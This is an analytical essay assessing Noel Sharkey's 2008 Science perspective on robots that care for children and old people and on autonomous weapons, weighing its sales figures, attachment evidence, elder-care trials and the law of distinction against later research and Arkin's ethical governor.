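# Noel Sharkey's "The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics" (2008)

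## What does the essay say, and how was it first received?

*The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics* is a two-page essay by the British roboticist Noel Sharkey, published in the journal *Science* on 19 December 2008. It discusses robots that look after children and old people, and weapons that would choose their own targets. Sharkey thought both were spreading, or about to spread, before anyone had settled what limits they should have, and he called for public and international discussion that would lead to guidelines. Nine months later he helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns for limits on armed robots. The essay is therefore of interest both for whether its warnings were right and for whether it helped start that campaign.

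Sharkey, born in Belfast in 1948, took a doctorate in psychology and became known among academics for his work in machine learning and cognitive science. He had been a professor of computer science at the University of Sheffield since 1994, but far more people in Britain knew him as the head judge of *Robot Wars*, a television contest in which machines built by amateur engineers fought each other. Talking to the public was also part of his job, as he held a senior media fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which distributes British government money for research. He credits an EPSRC fellowship in the essay's last note. He had been writing and speaking about the ethics of robots since about 2006, so the *Science* piece condensed views he had already expressed elsewhere.

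*Science* published "The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics" as a Perspective, a short signed commentary in which a specialist assesses a field. It has eighteen references and no original data, so its claims depend on the works it cites and don't carry the weight of a *Science* research paper.

A service robot does useful work for people outside factory production, at home or in a profession. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, uses much the same definition in *World Robotics* (2025). The category includes vacuum cleaners, milking robots and, in the counts of 2008, military robots. A care robot is a service robot that looks after, assists or keeps company with a child or an old person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The alternative is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person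 must decide on each use of lethal force.

### The argument

Sharkey begins by saying that sales of service robots had risen sharply since the turn of the century, to an estimated total of about 5.5 million in 2008, compared with 1 million industrial robots in operation. He gives a projection of 11.5 million service robots by 2011. Part of the reason was price, since robots were 80% cheaper in 2006 than in 1990. They had also become mobile and able to interact with people, because engineers had combined better control software, sensors and small fast computers with techniques for recognising speech and faces and for displaying emotion. But he says artificial intelligence had not produced the truly intelligent machines promised early on. The rest of his argument depends on this point, because the danger he sees is that people will hand delicate work to machines of modest ability.

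Sharkey first discusses robots that care for children and old people. Companies in Japan and South Korea had developed robots that could play games with a child, hold a conversation, watch through cameras and raise an alert when the child moved out of range. Sharkey does not object to short periods of this, which he compares to watching television. He worries that because these robots keep a child physically safe, parents could leave the child with one for many hours or even days, and nobody knew how that would affect the child's development. Similarly, he argues that robots that feed and bathe old people and give them reminders can help them go on living at home, but may also deprive them of the human contact they got from their carers. He writes that no law or guideline covered robot minders except the general law of negligence, which no court had yet applied to one.

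Sharkey then turns to war. Coalition forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had deployed more than 5,000 mobile robots, mostly for surveillance and bomb disposal. Some ground robots carried guns, though Sharkey knew of no report that one had killed anybody. The Predator and Reaper aircraft had been used in many strikes, and innocent people, including children, had died in them. All of these weapons still had a human in the loop, but Sharkey was concerned that future robots would act by themselves. He expected this because one soldier cannot control several robots, yet Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme with estimated costs of more than $230 billion, aimed to let one soldier launch large attacks by many robots on the ground and in the air. He objects that no computer system could tell combatants from innocent people at close quarters.

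Both halves of the essay follow the same argument. A kind of robot spreads because it is cheap or saves labour. People either don't know how it affects those in its charge or expect more of it than it can do, and no existing rule fits, so the limits on its use should be discussed before they are settled by habit.

The parallel between robot nannies and armed robots is looser than it looks, though. Sharkey writes that the effects of long exposure on children are unknown, and he accepts that nobody could run the controlled experiment. He is more certain about weapons, holding that no existing system can do the job. The law differs too. Almost no rules covered robot nannies, whereas the laws of war already oblige attackers to spare civilians, including when they use armed robots. Sharkey complains that those laws define a civilian too loosely for a programmer to use. If a machine cannot obey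 an existing law, that would seem to support something firmer than guidelines, at the least a halt until it can, but Sharkey does not go that far in *Science*.

In the closing paragraph, Sharkey tells roboticists to keep in mind the harm their work could do. He wants the public and the international community to discuss the matter and agree on guidelines for safe and ethical use before "the guidelines set themselves". Earlier, he asks for a public debate on the limits of robot child care, so that the industry and busy parents do not make the decision alone. He does not call for a ban, a treaty or a moratorium, nor does he draft guidelines or say who should write them.

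The essay does not raise superintelligence as a concern either. In an interview for The Independent's *Robot wars*, Sharkey called current robots "dumb machines not much brighter than the average washing machine", and added that he would not have these concerns if he expected robots to surpass people in intelligence. He also distinguished the rules he wanted, which were for the people who use robots, from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, which were for robots to follow.

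### What the sales figures count

Sharkey took his figures from the IFR's yearly survey, and the press repeated them. They are easy to misread, because a number of robots can mean those sold in one year, all those ever sold, or those still working.

The IFR counted service robots by total units sold, but industrial robots by the number in operation, which was 994,000 in 2007. Its slides for a press conference in June 2008, IFR's *World Robotics 2008* (2008), give about 3.5 million robots for private use and almost 40,000 for professional use sold up to 2006. So when Sharkey writes that service robots far outnumber industrial ones, he is probably comparing every service robot ever sold, including those that no longer work, with industrial robots still in use. Service robots also outnumber industrial ones when both are counted by total sales. According to figures in IFR's *World Robotics 2009*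 (2009), makers had sold about 7.2 million robots for private use by the end of 2008, compared with some 1.97 million industrial robots since the end of the 1960s. The figure of 5.5 million service robots was therefore, if anything, too low.

The forecast was about right if the 11.5 million meant the total to which the 5.5 million would grow, as Sharkey presents it. According to Robohub's *2011 industrial and service robotics statistics* (2012), makers sold 2.5 million personal robots in 2011, up 15% on the year before, which implies roughly 2.2 million in 2010. Adding those two years' sales to the 7.2 million gives 11.9 million, even without counting sales in 2009.

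But Sharkey may have mistaken a forecast of additional sales for a forecast of the total. In its 2009 report, IFR forecast that about 11.6 million personal robots would be sold between 2009 and 2012, on top of those already sold. If Sharkey's 11.5 million came from the previous year's version of that forecast, the real prediction would have been about 17 million by 2011, and the market fell well short of it. The two sales figures are close enough to make this reading at least as likely as the first.

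Sharkey's sales figures have little to do with care robots. The private robots of 2008 were mainly vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers and toys, and people bought about 940,000 robot vacuum cleaners that year. The IFR described the market for robots that help disabled people as still small, and it stayed small, with 159 sold in 2012. Military robots were counted as professional robots, and defence, rescue and security machines together made up about 20,000 of the 63,000 professional robots sold by the end of 2008. The totals show that service robots in general were spreading, but Sharkey uses them to add urgency to his concerns about two small parts of the market, care robots and military robots.

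Robot numbers have grown greatly since then. Makers sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots and almost 250,000 professional ones in 2025, according to an IFR release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). One year's consumer sales are now about three times the figure Sharkey gave for 2011. The number of industrial robots in operation has risen from 1 million to 5 million, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026). These ratios are rough. The IFR strongly discourages comparing its yearly reports because the sample of companies changes, and it no longer counts military robots. Household machines still make up most of the consumer figure, so it does not show a boom in robot nannies.

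### The first press reports

The day before the essay was published, the University of Sheffield's press office issued a release, *British scientist warns we must protect the vulnerable from robots* (2008), that focused on the care half of the essay. It mentions the military only once, in a list of those who will decide how people use robots if no international body does. Sharkey had written that robots "for care and for war" were just two of many problem areas, but the release called robots for care "just one of many" and left war out of that sentence. It also described robots for feeding, bathing and medicine reminders as already in widespread use, which Sharkey had not claimed, and added the phrase "before it is too late".

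The technology site TechRadar used that phrase in the headline of an article by Mark Harris, *Scientist demands protection from robots 'before it's too late'*. Harris told readers that Sharkey was more concerned about robots caring for children and the elderly than about "a horde of mechanical warriors", and left out autonomous weapons. He seems to have worked from the release, since he gave 2010 as the date for the 11.5 million robots, which fits the release's "the next two years", whereas Sharkey gave 2011.

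Discover Magazine headlined its post on the essay *What Are the Repercussions of Hiring a Robot to Care for Granny?* The post began with babysitting robots and left weapons, "a completely different arena", until last, but it did report Sharkey's claim that machines cannot distinguish combatants from innocent people. The market figure was easy to misread, and the writer took 5.5 million to be the number of robots sold in 2008 alone.

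The Independent was a partial exception. Its headline mentioned war, and the reporter listed combat alongside babysitting and care of the elderly in the second paragraph. Even so, the article opened with people left without human contact and discussed drones only after long passages on robot companions and bathtubs. In the article, Sharkey was more specific than he had been in *Science*, calling for guidelines that set a limit on people's contact with robots.

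The press office was only partly responsible for this. The essay discusses care first and gives it six of its thirteen paragraphs, compared with three for weapons. A robot nanny probably also had more appeal as a news story in the week before Christmas than a Pentagon planning document.

Readers who already followed the subject divided their attention differently. On 5 January 2009, the machine ethics blog *Moral Machines* posted the text under a short notice that gave equal weight to battlefield robots and care robots. All three comments that followed, including one from the philosopher Colin Allen, were about robotic guns on the borders of Israel or South Korea, which Sharkey had not mentioned in the essay.

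The essay was also used in teaching. In the undated worksheet *Noel Sharkey's Paper, "The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics"*, course staff at UT Austin asked students to list the benefits and risks of care robots and of battlefield robots, and to describe a reasonable balance in each case. The staff expected widely divergent views and told students there was no right answer. Students would have had to look beyond the essay for the benefits of battlefield robots. Sharkey grants that care robots can entertain children and keep old people independent, but for armed robots he gives little more than the military's own reason for wanting them, that a few soldiers could do the work of many.

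## Was it right about robots that care for children and old people?

### The argument about children

Sharkey feared that parents would leave children for long periods with robots that kept them safe and amused. Since nobody could test the effects on children, he pointed to evidence from infant monkeys that could form attachments only to inanimate substitutes for their mothers. These monkeys grew up unable to deal normally with others. He also doubted that the law of negligence would help much, because neglect in the home is harder to prove than physical abuse.

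Sharkey concludes only that the public should discuss limits, so he needs to show that serious harm is possible, not that it is likely. He relies on two pieces of research, one on whether children bond with robots and one on what happens to an infant whose only bond is with an object. He has no evidence that parents would leave children with robots for several days, and he names no family that had done so for even one day.

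### What the toddlers did with QRIO

Sharkey writes that American research and large-scale testing by the Japanese firm NEC had demonstrated "close bonding and attachment by children", most of whom preferred a robot to a teddy bear. He gives no reference for NEC's testing. The American research is *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center* (Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan, 2007). It used QRIO, a 23-inch-tall humanoid prototype that Sony had built at great cost, not a child-minding robot.

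The researchers put QRIO in a nursery classroom in San Diego for 45 sessions between March and July 2005. About a dozen children under two used the room, and they could wander off to other play areas at any time. Sessions averaged about 50 minutes, so the robot was with the children for less than 40 hours in five months. A teacher and a researcher in charge of safety were always in the room when a child was. A human operator also helped the robot by sending it a simple instruction (turn this way, sit down, giggle) about once every two minutes.

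Five students then watched video of 15 of the sessions and turned a dial to rate the quality of the interaction. Their ratings rose over the first 27 sessions, when QRIO used its full repertoire. The ratings fell sharply over the next 15, when the researchers made the robot predictable, at one stage having it dance to the same song 20 times in a row. They recovered in the last three, when the researchers restored the full repertoire.

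Tanaka and colleagues also counted touches and hugs. At first the toddlers touched QRIO quite differently from how they touched each other, but by the end they touched it in almost the same places, mostly on the hands and arms. They never hugged the teddy bear the researchers had left in the room, though it had been popular with children of that age before. When QRIO lay down because its battery was low, the toddlers put a blanket over it and said "night-night".

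The paper concludes that "long-term bonding and socialization" had occurred, and it's easy to see why Sharkey cited it. But it did not measure attachment, which in developmental psychology means a young child's lasting bond with a particular caregiver. Petters, Waters and Schönbrodt, in *Strange Carers*, list what distinguishes an attachment from other ties. The child prefers that person, especially when frightened, knows them well, has very few others like them, and grieves at their loss. Above all, the child uses the person as a secure base, exploring from them and running back to them for comfort. (Everett Waters was a co-author of the 1978 book on the "strange situation", the standard laboratory test, in which an observer watches how an infant behaves when the caregiver leaves and comes back.)

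By that list, the San Diego toddlers knew QRIO well and preferred it to their toys. Nobody tested whether they would go to it when frightened, or whether they preferred it to their teachers. If anything, the researchers' observations suggest that the children didn't see QRIO as a parent, because they looked after it. They tucked it in and helped it up when it fell, and early on some of them cried when it fell. Toddlers treat dolls and smaller children this way, and the researchers themselves reported that the children came to treat QRIO as a peer. The study is good evidence that small children will grow fond of a robot, but not that they will treat it as a parent.

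The study also casts doubt on the idea of a robot nanny. According to Tanaka and colleagues, people seldom spent more than ten hours in total with a commercial robot before losing interest. QRIO held the children's interest past that limit, but it was an expensive prototype with a human helper, and they tired of it within minutes when it repeated itself. A toddler in 2008 would probably have lost interest in a cheap robot long before treating it as a substitute mother. That is only partly reassuring, since a parent could still leave a bored child with it.

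### What Harlow's monkeys can tell us

The monkey research began with the American psychologist Harry Harlow. In *The Nature of Love* (1958), he described taking newborn macaques from their mothers and giving eight of them two artificial mothers each, a wire frame and a block of wood covered in sponge rubber and terry cloth. Four got their milk from the wire mother and four from the cloth one. All eight came to spend far more time on the cloth mother, whichever one fed them, and this lasted through 165 days of testing. In a strange room, they clutched the cloth mother, went off to examine something and then returned to her. Their signs of distress fell by half when she was there.

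Harlow's infant monkeys used a cloth mother as a secure base, whereas nobody showed that children used QRIO that way. But Harlow's 1958 paper doesn't report the social dysfunction that Sharkey describes. Harlow thought the infants loved the cloth mother as strongly as normal infants loved their real mothers, though he had only two normal infants for comparison. The dysfunction appears in later work, and Sharkey cites a biography of Harlow rather than any of the experiments.

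Zhang (2017), in *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, reviews about sixty years of these studies and confirms that the damage was real. Monkeys that grew up without companions, especially in their first six months, rocked, clutched themselves, were excessively fearful, mated badly and failed to back away when another monkey threatened them. Zhang separates several rearing conditions. Some infants lived in total isolation, unable even to see or hear another monkey, some had a surrogate mother, and some had a surrogate and spent time with monkeys their own age. A surrogate seems to have helped the isolated monkeys a little, giving them enough security to show less disturbed behavior and make crude approaches to others. So the harm came from the lack of other monkeys, which a cloth mother could not make up for, and not from the surrogate itself.

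This matters for how far the comparison reaches. If a child had a robot and almost nobody else, the monkeys are a fair warning, because they show that an infant can cling to a thing, take comfort from it and still develop badly. For a child who spends the afternoon with a robot and the evening with its parents, they tell us very little. Even the monkeys that had a surrogate and some time with other young monkeys had no mother to go back to. (They bit themselves more than monkeys raised by their mothers or with peers, so the mixed arrangement was not harmless for them.)

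A robot also responds, unlike a block of wood. There is a hint in the monkey research that this would help. When researchers hung the cloth mother from the ceiling so that it swung, the infants developed more normally than with a stationary one, and infants raised with dogs did better still. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010), to their credit, report both results in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, even though they weaken the comparison.

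They also use human evidence that would have supported the *Science* essay better than the monkey studies did. In a 2007 study, also in *Science*, Charles Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned some young children in Romanian institutions to foster families and left the others where they were. Those who stayed had much lower intellectual performance. Although the study tested the effects of institutional neglect rather than care by a robot, it is about as close as anyone could ethically come to the experiment that Sharkey said nobody could run.

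### The exchange over robot nannies

The 2010 paper is the full version of an argument that takes up a few paragraphs in *Science*. Noel Sharkey wrote it with Amanda Sharkey, also a computer scientist at Sheffield, and *Interaction Studies* published it with a set of commentaries.

Its main addition is an account of what a robot would get wrong. An infant becomes securely attached to someone who notices its signals, understands them and responds suitably. Sharkey and Sharkey accept that a robot could respond promptly, and even match the expression on a child's face. But a child may cry because she has lost a toy or because someone has abused her, and the right response depends on knowing which. Mothers who misread their babies, for instance by playing with them when the babies are tired, tend to have insecurely attached children. Sharkey and Sharkey infer that a child left with a robot would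 at best become insecurely attached to it, and more likely develop an attachment disorder.

This is a plausible extrapolation, but the paper admits that it has no direct experimental support. It also admits that robot researchers use "attachment" and "bonding" more loosely than developmental psychologists do. The QRIO evidence has this problem, so it is odd that *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, a later chapter by Sharkey and Sharkey, says the toddlers had "formed attachments" to QRIO.

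To show that parents might do this, Sharkey and Sharkey quote customer reviews of a Hello Kitty robot. One mother, who said she spent most of her time at home on the computer and phone, wrote that it kept her 18-month-old occupied "for hours on end". Sharkey and Sharkey say they could not authenticate the reviews. They also concede that a couple of hours a day with a robot is probably no worse than watching television, so their argument depends on how many hours parents would use it.

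In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, thinks parents would use a robot nanny much as they use television. She argues that no company wants to be liable for damage to a child, so manufacturers will sell these machines as toys or monitors and play down what they can do. Parents will discover that a robot keeps a child busy, but most will not think it can raise the child, and someone will still have to be nearby for emergencies. Bryson worries instead that some children may come to prefer robots because they are more predictable than people, at the expense of bonds with parents and friends. This could happen at quite ordinary levels of use, which makes it in some ways more troubling than the Sharkeys' extreme case. She adds that such a robot might equally give a child stability and comfort.

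Petters and colleagues doubt that a part-time robot would become an attachment figure. They compare the robot to a nurse and the parent to the doctor in charge, and expect the child's real attachment to remain with the parent. If a parent used the robot selfishly, the child would suffer mainly because the parent was unavailable. I find this the most useful of the replies because it shifts the question from what the robot is like to what the parent does with the time it frees up.

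Others were more dismissive. David Feil-Seifer and Maja Matarić, who worked on robots for therapy, argued that the robots would not fool anyone for long, since the children in their studies quickly saw that a robot was less socially intelligent than a person. Javier Movellan, who co-wrote the QRIO study whose data Sharkey had used to support his warning, thought that children over a year old would come to no harm because they would already have formed their main attachments.

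In *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) answer that they were worried about babies and preschoolers, whereas Feil-Seifer and Matarić had studied children aged 5 to 15. A small child can also grow fond of a robot that doesn't seem socially competent, just as toddlers grow fond of blankets. They answer Movellan by quoting his own paper's conclusions about bonding. They accept a suggestion by Blay Whitby and others that robot nannies would arrive by stealth, as well-meaning parents under pressure at work gradually left the child for longer.

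Sharkey and Sharkey also say that they presented the extreme case on purpose. Engineers test a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the trouble began, and they wanted to do the same with robot care. But engineers can also test lighter loads. Nobody had done this for children, and Sharkey and Sharkey did not know whether an hour or two of robot care a day would do some smaller harm. The essay was right that the effects of long exposure were unknown, and that near-exclusive care would be dangerous, which almost every commentator accepted. It had much less reason to expect that parents would leave their children almost entirely to robots, and there is no sign that they have in the later sales figures, which household machines still dominate.

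### Three claims about old people

Besides worrying that care robots will displace human contact, Sharkey claims that robot companions such as Paro, a soft seal that responds to touch, do not relieve old people's isolation. He also claims that such robots may succeed only because people are deluded about what they are.

Care robots could reduce human contact even if they work well. For someone living alone, the person who comes to help with lunch may be the only visitor that day, and a good feeding robot could end the visit. Sharkey and Sharkey add a medical concern, citing studies in which old people with good social networks had less cognitive decline and dementia. But whether the visits stop depends on the care service, which could use the time saved to let staff sit and talk, or could cut the staff. Sharkey gives no evidence of which was happening. I'd call this a sound warning about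 budgets, and the risk is greatest where money for care is already short.

Sharkey is much blunter about Paro, calling such robots toys that "do not alleviate elder isolation", and here too he cites nothing. There was already some evidence against this claim. In a randomised trial published in March 2008, nine months before the essay, Marian Banks and colleagues assigned nursing-home residents to weekly visits from a living dog, weekly visits from Sony's robot dog AIBO, or no visits. The trial had only 38 residents, but loneliness fell in both groups that had visits, compared with the group that had none. Hayley Robinson and colleagues got a similar result for Paro in 2013, among 40 residents of a home in New Zealand who either had sessions with the robot seal for 12 weeks or carried on with their usual activities.

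A larger Australian trial, published by Wendy Moyle and colleagues in 2017, covered 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes. It compared Paro with usual care and with the same seal with its robotic functions switched off. People looked at and talked to the working seal more than the switched-off one. The working seal also did better than usual care on pleasure and agitation as scored from video, though a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference. The switched-off seal had some effect on mood too, so part of Paro's effect may be one that any soft toy would have. The trial did not measure loneliness.

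These trials refute Sharkey if he meant that Paro cannot make people feel less lonely. But he wrote of isolation, and a person can score lower on a loneliness questionnaire without seeing anybody more often. The New Zealand trial comes closest to testing whether the robot reduces isolation, because the researchers also watched what happened in the home, and residents talked to each other more when the seal was there. In all these trials, however, somebody brought the robot to people who already lived among others. None tested the use that Sharkey feared, which is giving a seal to a widow alone in a flat and then visiting her less.

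### Is it wrong to be fooled by a robot?

The charge of delusion comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, whose 2002 article on robot dogs Sharkey cites. Sparrow argued that to benefit much from a robot pet, people must "systematically delude themselves" about their relation with it. He held that we have a weak duty to see the world accurately, so this sentimentality is a moral failing and designing robots to encourage it is unethical. On this view, evidence that owners are happier does not answer the objection, because their happiness depends on a mistake.

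One reply is that someone can stroke a robot seal, talk to it and enjoy its response while knowing that it is a machine, much as people weep at films. The 2008 dog trial offers a little support, since the residents who grew most attached to AIBO were not the ones whose loneliness fell most. Attachment is not the same as delusion, but if the benefit came from mistaking the robot for a loving animal, one would expect the most attached residents to benefit most.

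It is harder to say that small children know they are pretending. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a study in which preschoolers credited both the robot dog AIBO and a stuffed dog with feelings and thoughts, but mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and AIBO only 39 times. It is therefore too simple to say that the children either were or weren't fooled. People with advanced dementia, who are among those for whom care homes buy Paro, may also be unable to keep in mind that they are pretending.

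The other reply, from the Sharkeys, is that a harmless illusion is not wrong in itself. Parents take children to puppet shows and go along with the idea that the puppets are alive. Sharkey and Sharkey write that what matters is the illusion's purpose and consequences. It becomes harmful when it draws a child into a false relationship, or when it leads parents to think that a robot can do more than it can. This view is much milder than Sparrow's, and milder than the tone of the *Science* essay. It also makes the objection depend on the other two claims. If Paro comforts someone who still has visitors, there is little to object to, and if it replaces the visitors, the main harm is their absence.

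### The rules

Sharkey was roughly right that only negligence law applied to robot minders, but that law could be stricter than he implied. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a 2004 English case in which two parents left their 16-month-old alone for up to three hours, on about three occasions, while they went to work. The court convicted both and sentenced them to two years in prison, although there was no evidence that the child was physically harmed.

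A robot would complicate such a case. If the parents had been in another room with a baby monitor, a prosecution would have been very unlikely. A robot that watches the child, raises the alarm and lets the parents speak through it is better than a baby monitor, so the Sharkeys think negligence would be hard to prove if the parents could be back within a couple of minutes. Only the courts could settle how much further away the parents could go. Emotional harm would be even harder to prove, because children have emotional problems for many reasons. The case for neglect becomes weaker as the robot gets better at keeping the child physically safe, even if the child is lonely.

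There are more rules now, but they mostly address dangers other than leaving children and old people with robots for too long. In 2014 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. It mainly covers physical hazards, such as a robot falling on someone or gripping too hard, and it excludes robot toys. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age or disability to distort their behaviour, where this is likely to cause significant harm. The ban could apply to a talking toy that manipulates a child into doing something dangerous, but would not obviously apply to a safe, pleasant toy that is on for ten hours a day. Neither the standard nor the Act limits how long a child or an old person may be left with a machine.

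## Was it right that machines cannot tell combatants from civilians?

Sharkey's main objection to autonomous weapons is that they could not obey the principle of distinction, the most basic rule in the law of war. The rule requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to aim only at combatants and other military targets. It appears in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

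### What the law says a civilian is

A programmer looking for a definition of a civilian would find one in Article 50 of the Protocol, but it works by exclusion. A civilian is anyone who does not belong to certain groups, such as a country's armed forces, militias that meet set conditions, and inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. Sharkey shortens this to someone who is not a combatant, which makes it sound emptier than it is, because the law does describe the groups. (He also dates the Geneva Conventions to 1944. They date from 1949, and his later papers give the right year.)

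The bigger difficulty for a machine is that it often can't detect who belongs to an armed group. For wars against such groups, *Civilian person*, an entry in the International Committee of the Red Cross's casebook, defines civilians as people who belong neither to a state's armed forces nor to an organised armed group. A uniform shows membership, but many of the fighters in Iraq and Afghanistan wore none. A camera may detect no sign that a man joined a group in the past.

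Conduct also matters, because civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose their protection, though they remain civilians. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* explains that they lose it only for as long as they take part. States have not agreed on exactly what counts as taking part. So two men with the same clothes and the same rifle can have different legal protection because of what each is doing or about to do.

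Article 50 also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Sharkey leaves this out of the *Science* essay, although it is the part that would help a programmer most, because it supplies a default of not firing when a person's status is uncertain. But Article 50 doesn't specify how much doubt should prevent an attack, and a machine programmed to fire only when certain would hardly ever fire in a town.

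### Why armies would want robots that choose

Sharkey expected armies to build these weapons anyway, because they wanted robots as "force multipliers" that would let a few soldiers do the work of many. In his 2012 chapter *Killing Made Easy*, he adds that remotely operated robots cost more to make and need many support staff. The US Air Force's plan for 2009 to 2047 described a single pilot commanding a swarm of aircraft. People would move from being in the loop to being "on the loop", watching the machines carry out decisions.

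This argument has a gap, because a soldier who cannot steer ten robots could let them steer themselves and still approve each shot. Sharkey cites a trial by the arms company BAE Systems in which several unmanned aircraft completed a series of tasks by themselves, but aircraft can do that without choosing whom to kill. To show that using many robots leads to autonomous weapons, he also needs to show that requests for approval would come faster than one person can judge them. That is plausible for a swarm in a fast battle, but much less so for a few robots guarding a road.

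### Children with toy guns

In *Science*, Sharkey gives three reasons why no computer system could tell combatants from civilians at close quarters. Programs need a clear definition of a noncombatant, and there isn't one. Sensors are not good enough, particularly against insurgents in cities. And no system can reason about the huge number of situations in which it would be wrong to use lethal force.

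Human Rights Watch adapted an example from the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello in which two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A human soldier would probably understand the scene and hold fire, but a robot might see two armed people and a third running towards it.

An instruction such as "if civilian, do not shoot", Sharkey's example in *Killing Made Easy*, is useless here unless the robot can work out that all three are civilians. Its sensors may detect that they are human but not that the guns are plastic. Even a camera that recognised every toy gun would not be enough, since children sometimes carry real ones. Sharkey gives the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. To get these cases right, the robot would have to work out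 why people are acting as they are.

Human Rights Watch also repeats an argument by Guarini and Bello that a system without emotions cannot use its own to predict people's emotions. This is true but proves little, because there are other ways to predict them. A machine that has never been afraid could still learn that parents run towards children in danger.

The example also doesn't show that a person would do better. A tired soldier who had come under fire that morning might shoot the mother. Sharkey admits that even experienced troops find these situations hard, which leaves open what standard a machine should have to meet.

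### Not yet, or never?

The essay does not clearly separate what machines could do in 2008 from what they could ever do. Sharkey writes that no computational system "can" tell combatants from innocent people, but also that suitable reasoning systems do not "yet" exist. His claim was right about the technology of 2008, and even the leading advocate of autonomous weapons did not say that the problem had been solved. Extending the claim to all possible machines would require a separate argument, which the essay doesn't give.

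Sharkey later came closer to the stronger claim. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he suspects that telling combatants from civilians as well as humans do "may be computationally intractable", meaning roughly that no computer could do the necessary calculation in a practical amount of time. He offers no proof, and he concedes in a footnote that some "black swan event" could change his mind. He thinks nobody should stake civilian lives on such an event, which is a reasonable view about risk whether or not the problem is intractable.

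### What happens when machines learn from examples?

The premise that a machine needs a definition of a civilian has aged worst. Sharkey compares a program to a knitting pattern, because someone has to specify every step. That describes much of the software of 2008, but a modern vision system learns from labelled pictures. Machines recognise dogs very well even though nobody can write down a complete definition of a dog. If all civilians looked different from all combatants, a machine could learn to tell them apart without using the definition in Article 50.

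Someone must still decide which of the people in the training pictures were combatants. This is easy for soldiers in uniform, and Sharkey accepts in *Killing Made Easy* that if every enemy in a war wore a clearly marked uniform, the problems might be much like those of ordinary bombardment. But the right label for a man digging beside a road depends on whether he is burying a bomb or mending a drain, and perhaps on whom he works for. If the picture doesn't contain that information, adding more pictures like it won't help. Where lawyers disagree about what counts as taking part in the fighting, the machine will learn the view of whoever labelled the pictures.

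Some of the missing information can come from other sources, such as hours of earlier video, intercepted calls or a question shouted to the man. Human soldiers use these sources too, so the problem is not unique to machines. A better camera would solve only part of it.

The premise about reasoning is also weaker than it was. Given a description of the mother and her children, a general-purpose AI model of 2026 can explain why she is running. Doing this reliably from a moving drone, through smoke, in a second or two, is much harder, especially when the enemy is trying to fool the system. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said this year that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", according to an AFP article in Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026). Amodei's objection is narrower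 than Sharkey's, because systems can become more reliable.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who worked on the question for the US Army, thought robots might one day obey the law of war better than soldiers do. He designed software he called an ethical governor, which would have to approve each attack before a robot could fire.

Human Rights Watch describes two steps in the check. The governor first compares the attack with the prohibitions in the law of war and in the rules of engagement, the orders on when troops may shoot. A single violation stops the attack, and even a permitted attack can proceed only if the robot's orders require it. The governor then estimates the chance of success and the likely harm to civilians. The robot may fire only if the attack keeps that harm to a minimum, given the target's military importance.

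In a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, Arkin gives six reasons robots might come to outperform soldiers. They do not need to protect themselves, so they can wait when unsure of a target. They may have better sensors, and they feel neither anger nor fear. They can combine more information faster than a person. They can report crimes by the soldiers they work with, which might deter some of those crimes. Engineers can also build them not to distort new information to fit what they expect, as people do. Arkin thinks this human habit helped cause the USS *Vincennes* to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people.

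The point about self-protection is his best answer to the toy-gun example. A soldier who waits to find out whether the guns are real may die, whereas a robot that waits may only be damaged. But the argument is weaker when the robot is protecting a soldier who is standing next to the children. Insurgents could also learn that the robots hesitate and take advantage of the delay.

In his 2009 book, Arkin wrote that it was too early to say whether a robot could comply effectively with the law this way. Eight years later, he still described research on ethical robots as in its "very early stages" and battlefield use as probably "a decade or two away".

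### Sharkey's reply

In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), Sharkey discussed distinction along with several other worries. He warned that the US plan to take people out of the loop in stages could breach both distinction and proportionality, the rule that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. He also pointed to remotely piloted drones, which had extended the reach of legally questionable killings by intelligence agencies. Better target recognition would not remove that worry, since a robot could identify its target perfectly and the killing could still be unlawful.

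Sharkey answered Arkin directly in 2012, writing that Arkin's governor is a "back-end system" that relies on information from other systems nobody had yet built. It has no sensors, so it cannot by itself tell a baby from a wounded soldier, or "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. This seems a decisive objection to citing the governor as progress on distinction, because the governor sets out what a robot should do once it has identified the people in front of it, and Sharkey's objection was that the robot would be unable to identify them.

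He made a similar point about proportionality. The US military already used software to help choose the bomb that would kill the fewest people near a target. The harder decision is whether to strike at all, which means weighing civilian lives against military advantage when nobody can measure the two on the same scale.

Sharkey also objects to Arkin's vocabulary. Arkin proposed giving robots guilt, which in his design is a single number that goes up with each perceived ethical violation. When the number reaches a threshold, the robot stops firing. Sharkey compares this to a thermostat and thinks "weapons disabler" would be a more honest name, because "guilt" suggests that the robot understands its responsibilities. He is right that the word could mislead a politician, but a weapon that disables itself after repeated mistakes might still be well worth having.

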